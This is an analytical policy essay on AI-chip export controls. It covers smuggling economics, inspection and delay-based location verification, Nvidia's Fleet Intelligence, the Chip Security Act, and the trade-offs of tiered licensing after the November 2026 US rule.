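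The AI chip cases have so far led mainly to criminal charges against individuals and small companies, and to trade blacklisting. A fine of twice the purchase price is a serious deterrent when the gap between purchase and resale prices is small. In the earlier break-even example, a chip costs 100, moving it costs 10 and it resells for 150. With a fine of 200, smuggling would become unprofitable once officials seized about one shipment in nine (40 ÷ 350 ≈ 11%). If the chip resold for 500, smuggling would stay profitable until they seized more than half of the shipments (390 ÷ 700 ≈ 56%). These calculations also assume that BIS can collect the fine, which is unlikely if the smuggler is a Malaysian shell company with no assets in the United States.

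High penalties therefore work best on the companies that supply the smugglers. Super Micro's compliance team, for example, held up suspicious shipments, presumably because the company had a lot to lose.

### Why an inspection can fail

The 2,107 servers counted at the Thai customer's premises were apparently non-working copies. A visitor who counts boxes and reads serial numbers off labels checks only the labels, which anyone with a printer can make. When Commerce Department officials came to inspect servers some months later, one of the accused men posed as an assistant from a local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald's description of the indictment.

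One recommendation is for companies to name their representatives before an inspection, so that officials can check who is showing them round. Inspectors should also test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. The strongest test requires a running chip to prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, which a copy cannot do.

Inspectors don't need to test every server. Suppose a tenth of the servers at a site are fake and an inspector tests 22 chosen at random. The chance that all 22 are genuine is:

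0.9²² ≈ 10%

If 10% of the servers are fake, 22 tests have a 90% chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 500 servers or 5,000. If only 1% were fake, the inspector would need about 230 tests. If every server was a copy, as prosecutors allege in the Thai case, switching on one would have been enough. Sampling only works if the inspector chooses which servers to test and the owner can't prepare for the choice.

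An inspection also shows only what was there on the day. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could instead ask an owner to send a particular chip, identified by its serial number, to the nearest US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to get one back in time. The request would be a small burden on honest owners, since data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped label, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

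Inspecting by live video is cheaper than travelling, but an owner could fake the feed with AI. An auditor can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald draw a lesson from nuclear inspections in Iraq, where inspectors in the 1980s concentrated on the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors who visit only declared data centres could similarly miss chips kept at other sites.

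One proposal is for private auditors accredited by BIS to do much of this work, because BIS has too few staff. No accreditation scheme exists yet. Who chooses the auditor would matter a great deal, since one of the accused Super Micro employees allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections, return requests and delay measurements as highly effective, video as medium and paperwork checks as low. These ratings are their own judgement, and nobody has tested them against real smugglers.

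### What sellers have to find out

Checks before the sale are cheaper, and private companies can carry them out. Sellers already screen buyers against American blacklists and collect documents about them. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that sellers trace the buyer's owners, directors and subsidiaries, and get the address where the chips will run. Commercial software can search company registers for hidden links, but its results depend on the quality of the registers, and a new shell company may have no links to find.

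Before November 2026, a seller could truthfully claim not to know who a data centre's customers were if the operator refused to discuss them. Under the rule introduced that month, BIS treats such a refusal as the seller's knowledge of a forbidden use, which gives operators a reason to answer.

The first monthly reports on sales to American-owned companies in the five newly licensed countries will cover late November 2026, so BIS has learned little from them so far. Even with these reports, BIS will need someone to check that the chips stayed where the exporters sent them.

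Limits on rented computing power need different evidence. Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the rule, proposed that cloud companies report twice a year how much computing each large customer had used, calculated as the chips' speed multiplied by their number, the time they ran and how busy they were. But the limit of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power a restricted company has access to, and a customer that rented 800 H100s for one day would exceed it while using very little computing in total. Auditors would need to see how many chips were assigned to each customer at any one time. To catch a customer that spreads its work over many providers, the providers would have to compare records, as banks do to detect fraud.

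Sellers can also visit customers after delivery. Nvidia could spot the missing chips at Megaspeed because it knew what the company had bought, while BIS often lacks that information. Nvidia has announced that it will continue these visits but has not disclosed how it will enforce compliance or what happens to a customer that doesn't comply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out.

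### What the hubs are doing

American officials need the cooperation of foreign governments to inspect buildings and see company records abroad. BIS has threatened governments that don't cooperate. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

Malaysia has gone furthest in announcing its own measures. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a new law would make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. He said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. The requirement to disclose chips would cover only those subject to US export controls. The government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The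 Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

It is less clear what Malaysian law already forbids. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, cites the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 and extra requirements since July 2025 on the export and transit of American AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Yet his ministry was still reviewing whether existing laws could stop companies from re-exporting the chips. The trade ministry doesn't yet know which data centres have Chinese customers, because operators never had to tell it and most have confidentiality agreements. Operators that only provide space and power for other people's servers may not know who uses the chips either, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research.

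Electricity figures would help expose large discrepancies. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 2,000 eight-chip servers running at full load would use about 22 megawatts. If an operator had declared importing that many servers but its site drew only 1 megawatt, officials would have good reason to visit. Smaller gaps would be hard to interpret, because newer chips use more power and idle ones use less. Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to count chips from power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA, and noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites.

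The government's attitude to particular companies has been less clear. On 12 November Johari said it had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, but less than two weeks later he said agencies were checking the company. In between, the United States had blacklisted companies in Malaysia, and the government was preparing an advisory about them for data-centre operators (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). This could mean American pressure works, though Malaysian police had opened their own inquiry into Nvidia chip smuggling long before.

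Singapore relies more on existing law, and has charged people with making false statements to sellers about who would use the servers.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Most of the methods above depend on documents or on what people show an inspector. Delay-based location verification instead uses the speed of light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number for each check, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

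Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, or 100 km there and back, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, 40 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A signal between them needs at least 0.4 milliseconds for the round trip. Routers and the chip's own processing add to that, so the reply might take 3 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 300 km of Singapore. That area includes Johor, Singapore and part of Sumatra, but no part of China.

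Suppose the chip is actually in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore. Its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. An accomplice in Johor could receive the message and forward it, but this wouldn't shorten the delay, because only the chip can sign the number, so the signal still has to travel to Guangzhou and back.

| Chip's real location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply |
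|---|---|---|
| Johor | 40 km | 0.4 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Southern Hainan, the nearest part of China likely to have a data centre | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Guangzhou | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

If officials accepted only replies within 10 milliseconds, a chip in Johor would pass easily and a chip in China would always fail. Even a limit of 19 milliseconds would exclude chips in China.

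A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. Erich Grunewald, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes this timing method as a way to "rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply proves much less, because it could result from a congested network, a long cable route or a chip in another country. Officials would have to investigate slow replies in some other way.

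Supporters and researchers disagree about how easily an owner could cheat. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that an attacker can only add delay, which makes the possible area larger and looks suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald say that attackers can also reduce delay by using private fibre and faster connections. No signal can travel faster than light, but ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, so officials have to allow extra time. An attacker with a more direct line can use that time to cover distance. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, the attacker can hide a chip up to 1,000 km away. This hardly matters for Johor, because no part of mainland China is that close.

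The method is much weaker near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 150 km away, so a server there would have to reject any reply that took longer than 1.5 milliseconds, and many chips that were where they should be would miss that limit. Accuracy also limits what officials can learn in any country. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to show that a chip is not in China, but not which company has it. A Malaysian distributor could hand its servers to a different company across town without changing the delay.

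Researchers have already built a basic version of location checking for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Spread over 6 million chips a year, even the highest annual running cost is about $2 a chip.

A chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot locate chips during shipping or storage. Most of the alleged smugglers sent servers on to China before anyone had used them in the declared country, so those chips would never have replied. The missing replies would be a clue only if officials had a list of the chips that should be replying. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend a central register of chips and their declared locations. They would use delay measurements as a constant first check, video to follow up anything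 odd, and site visits for the riskiest cases. They also warn that an attacker who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool, in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips' performance. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive's Senate hearing, the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. Nvidia described the requirement as a way "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

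The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, which reads data from the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips the tool also confirms the hardware's identity cryptographically. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it collects the data without this confirmation. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will locate the chips.

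Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. *5G CATS* points out that operators can disable or remove the program because they control the computer it runs on. That matters less if Nvidia makes the program a condition of sale, because Nvidia knows which chips it has sold to whom and can ask about any that stop reporting. If Nvidia doesn't follow up, or keeps selling to customers whose chips have stopped reporting, the program will mainly record the locations of honest customers' chips.

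### A radio on the chip

*5G CATS*, which engineers at Texas A&M University published in November 2026, proposes building a 5G radio into the same package as the chip, which would avoid the operator's software. A licensed phone company would run a private 5G cell at each approved data centre. The chip would answer through that cell, and the verifier could compare the chip's report with the phone company's record of which cell it was using.

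The engineers wanted to reduce the spare time an attacker can use, which depends on how much the timing of honest replies varies. On ordinary 5G, the slowest reply the verifier would have to accept took about 39 milliseconds longer than the fastest, enough in theory to hide some 3,900 km of fibre. With a type of 5G designed for short, steady delays, the difference fell to 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide 260 km. In their simulations, the verifier then caught every attempt to relay messages over 300 km.

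After each successful reply, the chip would receive permission to keep computing for a short time. If it missed a check, it would stop when that permission ran out and start again after the next successful check. The verifier would report a chip as suspicious if it missed 9 or more of its last 1,000 checks. A compliant chip misses about one check in 1,000, so the chance of a false alarm in any run of 1,000 checks is about one in a million.

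The engineers have tested the idea only in simulations of one chip on an otherwise idle network, whereas a real data centre would have thousands of chips sharing the cell. The simulator also lacked some of the features they recommend. Manufacturers would have to redesign their chips, and every approved site would need its own 5G equipment, so this is a proposal for later generations of chips. Delay measurements over the internet could start within about a year.

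### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In early December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act has not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

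The Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism that can show whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted. It could choose among several, including site inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

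The department's choice matters more than the bill. A signed statement from the owner would be no better than the end-user certificates that smugglers already sign, while a signal from the chip would be hard to fake over long distances. CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

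In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, criticises the March 2026 version of the bill for offering "periodic" inspections, which give a dishonest owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The bill doesn't prevent unannounced visits, so the Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the rules. Rehman also objects that the department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips. If the bill passes in December 2026, chips could be exported without one until the end of 2027.

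### Objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives apparently disagreed in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says they responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster admits that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Nvidia has decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory, so it is hard to argue that tracking can't be done.

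The landmark servers cost little, according to the estimates. Compliance staff, inspections and investigations of false alarms would probably cost much more, and nobody seems to have estimated those costs for the whole industry.

Security is a more serious objection. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its protections. Any feature that makes a chip respond to an outside server gives attackers another target, and some government and military data centres don't connect their chips to outside networks at all. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, claims that the bill forbids such features. But the text it quotes states only that the bill does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism",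 so the Commerce Department or a manufacturer could still choose one if other laws allowed it.

A chip can report its location without anyone being able to switch it off. The delay method needs only a signature and a clock, and Infobae notes that the bill would let officials find diverted chips but not disable them. *5G CATS* would go further, since its chips stop working without permission. So would a proposal that Foster plans to introduce in 2027, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

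In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing had another reason to raise doubts because it was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia could still lose lawful sales if buyers in other countries believe the accusation. The accusation might also reduce smuggling, since a Chinese company that fears American tracking should be less willing to pay several times the normal price for a smuggled server.

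Software checks are easier to fake than checks built into the hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes this, but argues that smugglers would have to fake the location of thousands of chips to supply a large data centre. The number of chips may be a smaller obstacle than the paper suggests, because one relay could carry messages for a whole building, but distance is harder to overcome. The think tank also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward people who report smuggling. Under Cocom, a former employee's letter exposed the Toshiba sale after government checks had missed it, so paying informants may help as much as tracking when the paperwork looks right.

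None of these measures would do much about chips that have already been smuggled. Manufacturers could add delay checks to some existing models with a software update, but a company that bought smuggled chips has no reason to install it. Those chips will probably stay in use until they wear out or become too slow to be worth running.

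## Would more tiers mean more evasion?

Critics of tiered licensing argue that more tiers will mean more evasion. When a rule puts two buyers in different categories, the same chip is worth more to one than to the other, and somebody can profit by moving it between them. Each new category creates more opportunities for this trade. The critics expect most of it to go unpoliced, because BIS had only about 150 special agents in 2024 to watch every kind of controlled good.

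Gupta, Walker and Reddie's *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) made an early version of this argument about the lines between chips. It describes performance limits as a game of whack-a-mole, in which Chinese companies stockpile chips before each new limit, buy restricted ones through dealers or subsidiaries, and rent others abroad. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent said it trained on H20s, the slower chips then legal in China. This shows that Chinese engineers adapted well to the limits, but it is weaker evidence that the limits were futile, because Tencent might have trained a better model, or the same one sooner, on H100s.

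### When a line is worth crossing

A line between tiers creates a price gap only if buyers on the restricted side struggle to get chips lawfully. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre operator waits 90 days for a licence to buy B300s. At the late-November rent of $7.19 an hour, each chip could have earned about $15,500 in that time, or 23% of its price of about $69,000. The operator would have reason to pay at most that much to get round the licence, and probably much less, because the figure doesn't account for running costs or idle hours.

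The break-even formula shows how much this is worth to a smuggler. If a chip costs 100 to buy and 10 to move, and the penalty is 100, supplying the operator is profitable only if officials catch fewer than about 6% of shipments. If the licence took a year, during which the chip could have earned 92% of its price, the threshold would be 28%. For a server that sells for $3 million in Shenzhen, the threshold is about 67%.

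The price gap therefore grows with the time officials take to grant a licence, from small after a few weeks to large after a year. A cap creates no gap until the country reaches it, and then officials refuse every further application. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the price of a chip in Malaysia could have jumped within weeks of the country using up its cap of 49,900 H100s.

### More lines, but one best route

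Each pair of tiers has a boundary that chips can be smuggled across, so two tiers have one boundary, three have three and four have six. But a smuggler supplying Shenzhen uses the most profitable route, so the amount of smuggling depends mostly on how profitable that route is.

Suppose a chip costs 100, resells in China for 300 and carries a penalty of 100 if officials catch the shipment. A smuggler can choose between three hubs:

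| Hub | Cost of moving the chip | Chance of capture | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 170 |
| B | 30 | 15% | 110 |
| C | 50 | 30% | 30 |

If officials start licensing sales to A and this raises the chance of capture there to 40%, the average profit through A falls to 30. Smugglers move to B and earn 110, 35% less than they used to earn through A, even though the rules now have more dividing lines. Smuggling is still profitable, and officials would have to deal with B and C as well to end it. If fewer chips arrive and the Chinese resale price rises to about 371, B would be as profitable as A used to be.

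The critics have a stronger case against lines that a smuggler can cross by changing the paperwork. The November 2026 rule has one, because American-owned buyers in the five newly licensed countries need no licence. Two of the front companies that prosecutors have described, Janford Realtor and Hao Global, were American, and a similar company could rent space in Johor and order servers without applying for a licence. The seller would have to report the sale to BIS, and a Chinese ultimate parent would rule out the exemption, but front companies are set up to hide who is behind them. An American front does, however, have people in the United States whom the FBI can arrest.

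### Does licensing overload the enforcers?

A licence requirement can make a small agency's job easier. Before November, a server sent to a Malaysian buyer generally broke the rules only if it was meant for a forbidden user, so officials had to find out where it was going. Now any unlicensed shipment to a Malaysian-owned company is a violation, so officials can compare customs records with their list of licences and start with the shipments that don't match.

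The extra paperwork may be modest. BIS expects the November rule to bring about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, compared with the roughly 38,000 it handled in 2023. That estimate looks low, since Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-centre projects and a growing operator may need several licences. Each application also takes more thought than a routine one, because BIS has not told its officials or anyone else which factors to weigh.

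Officials' willingness to enforce the rule may matter more than their number. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. Such reluctance would weaken a simple ban as much as a system with many tiers.

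### A ban beside an open hub

The main reply to the critics is that evasion depends on the size of the price gap and how easy it is to cross, and that the number of tiers predicts neither well. From 2022 to November 2026 officials refused most advanced chips to China but required no licence for Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. This left one very large price gap, and anyone with a company registered in Kuala Lumpur could lawfully get chips most of the way to China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. A middle tier adds a check in hub countries like these, while the chips are still in a building that officials can visit.

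Diversion was also easier to hide in the hubs. Data centres in Johor used about 10 megawatts of computing equipment in 2021 and 900 in 2025, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Much of that growth was lawful, so a large order for servers there looked normal.

The effect of requiring licences for the hubs is not yet known, because the requirement began only on 19 November. Evidence from the countries that have needed licences since 2023 is mixed. Vietnam and the Emirates do not appear in the prosecuted cases, but C4ADS found shipments through Vietnam. A middle tier covering only some countries can also move the trade elsewhere without shrinking it much, as the Carnegie Endowment thought the early controls had done.

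The AI Diffusion Rule would have met this objection by requiring licenses for exports to nearly the whole world, though that would have meant requiring them even for Poland and Portugal. Some of its boundaries would still have been hard to police. One split the European Union, with ten members in the allied group and seventeen in the middle group, and there are no customs checks between Germany and Poland. After 2022, goods bound for Kazakhstan ended up in Russia by crossing a similar internal border.

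The small-order exception was another weakness because, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, those orders did not count towards the country cap. Ten companies in one country that each bought the maximum of 1,699 H100s a year would have received about 51,000 in three years without a licence, which is more than the cap.

### What to look for after 19 November 2026

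If the check at the hubs works, the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records of servers, which was $3.2 billion in 2024 and 2025, should shrink. But it would also shrink if smugglers left Malaysia, so the useful evidence will come from countries that still need no licence.

| What to watch | If the check works | If smugglers move |
|---|---|---|
| Servers missing between Malaysian and Chinese records | Fewer | Fewer |
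| Server imports in countries without a licence requirement | Grow roughly in line with their data centres | Grow much faster than their data centres |
| Servers missing between those countries' records and China's | Little change | More |
| B300 price in Shenzhen | Rises and stays high, unless demand falls | Rises, then falls back as new routes open |

The Carnegie Endowment named India and Latin America as likely next hubs. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) adds Norway and South Africa as candidates, which The Information had expected the rule to include but BIS left out.

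Import figures alone would be misleading, because India and Norway are building data centres. A better test is to compare imports with the power capacity added at data centres. If South Africa's server imports rose by $700 million, that would buy about 20,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade order, and those chips would need 28 megawatts. If the country's data centres had added only 10 megawatts, about 13,000 of the chips could not be running there.

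New routes into Russia through Central Asia opened within two to four months of the 2022 sanctions. On that timetable, new chip hubs would appear between mid-January and mid-March 2027, and in the trade statistics some weeks later. The early data will be hard to interpret for two reasons. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to four of the five countries, so imports there would have fallen regardless of what BIS did. Chinese AI companies had also tried to secure capacity abroad before the rule, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal, so October and early November are a poor baseline.

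The price in Shenzhen has risen since October, as both columns predict. The evidence from rents is similarly unclear. According to figures in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, the hourly rent of a B300 had begun to fall during October, before BIS acted, but was still 58% higher in late November than a year earlier.

The November limit applies in every foreign country, so renters can't escape it by moving to Norway. But they can use American data centres, which the limit doesn't cover, or hide who they are. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say Chinese companies are already exploring both the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties. The insiders think this is risky and that clusters large enough to train new models will be hard to find. Customs data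 would not show this displacement.

### Who wanted which rule

Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, set out the logic of the AI Diffusion Rule when it appeared in January 2025. By that logic, a worldwide licence would make diversion through hubs harder, while the caps and approvals kept most of the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the rule would help to build a "trusted technological ecosystem", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

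Anthropic, an American AI company, supported the rule in April 2025 but asked for a lower limit on the small-order exception, which it thought smugglers would use. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the rule was meant to hold back. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's examples of smuggling as "tall tales".

Semafor reports that Nvidia had called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the company backed the security standards but wanted the limits on middle-group countries removed, because buyers there would otherwise turn to China for a reliable supply of technology. Microsoft could have built outside the caps, but it would still have faced the 7% limit in each of those countries.

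European governments objected to the division of countries into tiers. On the day BIS published the rule, two members of the European Commission said it was in America's interest for the EU to buy American chips without limits. Polish ministers complained that the rule put Poland, a close military ally, in the middle group.

Several think tanks wanted narrower controls. Brookings thought the rule would damage American leadership. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* favors lists that many governments agree on, because a seller in one country then can't fill an order that another country has refused. That advantage is smaller for AI chips than for machine tools, since American law already covers nearly all AI chips. But governments that had agreed to a list would have more reason to open their companies' records to American investigators.

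### Reactions to the November rule

Singapore's government said it was studying the measure and asking Washington how its companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. It also said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. Its home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave little help with the Singapore investigation of Super Micro servers, according to Garekar.

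Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He added that nobody had yet given Malaysia evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and that he would need the shipping manifests before he could act. Data centres made up 35.2% of the investment the Malaysian government approved in the first nine months of 2026, The Straits Times reports, which gives it a reason to keep Washington satisfied but also to avoid looking too closely at large customers.

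The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Nvidia then began warning customers that the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would give BIS explicit power over rentals, could expose them to legal risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

Most of the public pressure in Congress is for stricter rules. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Senators are considering bills that would let Congress review chip licences for China and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Sceptics outside Congress include the American Action Forum, whose *AI Export Controls*,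 written before the rule, said the remote access bill would probably hold back American AI development as well as China's.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and promised unspecified measures to protect Chinese interests, according to Global News.

### What lawful buyers and allies pay

A licensing system can reduce smuggling and still do more harm than good. Suppose two companies in Johor, one American-owned and one Malaysian-owned, each order 100 B300 servers for $55 million. The American company needs no licence. If the Malaysian company waits 90 days for one, it loses up to $12.4 million in rental income at November prices, and its customers may sign long contracts with the American company. BIS has a reason to treat the two differently, since American companies are easier to investigate and punish, but the delay affects the Malaysian company in the same way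 as a subsidy to its competitor would.

Operators that relied on Chinese tenants also have to replace them. Ronit Jain, whose New York start-up Liquid Compute tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, told Bloomberg that operators in the Asia-Pacific region were trying to sell spare computing power to American buyers. Jain is building an exchange for that kind of trade, so he benefits if people believe him. Rents are still far above last year's, so the operators will probably find customers, though perhaps at lower prices than Tencent was paying.

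Resentment is harder to measure, but it matters for enforcement. American officials need Singaporean bank records, Malaysian customs files and permission to enter buildings. A government that thinks Washington treats its companies as suspects has less reason to provide them quickly.

### Can Chinese chips fill the gap abroad?

Microsoft warned in 2025 that excluded buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it sells abroad, and its known attempts to do so are small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government withdrew her statement within days. BIS had just warned companies that using Ascend chips could break American rules.

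Huawei couldn't meet the region's demand now. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The five newly licensed countries have 7 to 9% of the world's data-centre capacity. If their share of demand for AI chips were the same, Huawei's entire output would cover less than half of what they wanted and leave nothing for China.

Chinese buyers are themselves short of chips, and the November rule will worsen the shortage. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, provide a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. Huxiu puts the rented total at about a million, three-quarters of it in South-east Asia. Companies that lose access to these chips will compete for Huawei's limited supply of Ascend chips, so the rule probably reduces Chinese chip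 exports in the short run.

The longer-run effect could go the other way. DeepSeek has refined its V4-Pro model on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Huxiu, and an article in Hindustan Times cites people familiar with the matter as saying that it is also training its next flagship model on Ascend chips. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027, which will still trail Nvidia's best. Each large customer helps pay for better chips and software, and foreign buyers would benefit from both once Huawei had chips to spare. When that happens depends more on American limits on chipmaking equipment than on the tiers.

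### Four designs compared

Governments can choose between several ways of limiting China's access, and tiers are only one of them. The United States has tried or planned all four of these since 2022:

- A ban refuses chips to China and requires no licence elsewhere, as in October 2022.
- Tiers with caps license most of the world and limit each country's total, as in the AI Diffusion Rule.
- Sale with a fee lets China buy older chips, with a volume limit and a payment to the US government, as with the H200 since January 2026.
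- Rental under supervision lets Chinese companies use chips that stay in licensed data centres elsewhere. The November rule would work this way if BIS granted the licences.

A fee leaves a much smaller gap than a ban. If the government takes 25% of the revenue, a seller that wants 100 for a chip has to charge 133. With the usual costs, a smuggler who undercuts that price makes money only if officials catch fewer than about 10% of shipments. President Trump defended such sales after the November rule came out, saying "selling the other chips is a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. But the fee doesn't narrow the gap for B300s, which Chinese companies can't buy officially, and allowing sales for a fee gives China computing power that a ban would withhold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control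 Landscape* describes reopening H200 sales while Congress discussed limits on renting as sending mixed signals.

Supervised rental should reduce demand for smuggled servers, because few companies would pay $3 million for a machine they could lawfully rent for years at that price. But smugglers still moved hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024 and 2025, when renting was widely treated as legal. Some buyers want the hardware in China for secrecy, and others, such as military institutes, could never get a rental licence. Supervised rental also gives China more computing power than a strict limit would, though operators can cut off a tenant's access, which is not possible once an H200 is in China.

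| | Ban only | Tiers with caps | Sale with a fee | Rental under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price gap in China | Large | Large | Small for older chips, large for newer ones | Smaller, if officials grant licences |
| Ease of crossing it | Easy through unlicensed hubs | Harder; weak points at allied borders and small orders | Easy to divert chips inside China after a lawful sale | Chips stay put; tenants can hide behind other companies |
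| Work for officials | Tracing chips after the sale | Licences, caps and audits worldwide | Fewer licences, but customer checks in China | Continuous checks on tenants |
| Cost to lawful buyers elsewhere | Low | High for the middle group | Fewer chips if factories are full | Delays and paperwork for operators |
| Lawful computing power for China | Rented chips only | Little | Substantial, if BIS and Beijing both allow it | Whatever officials license |
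| Pull towards Chinese chips | Strong in China | Strong in China, some in the middle group | Weaker in China | Weaker in China |
| Evidence | Large-scale smuggling | None; never enforced | 879,000 chips approved; few known to have shipped | None yet |

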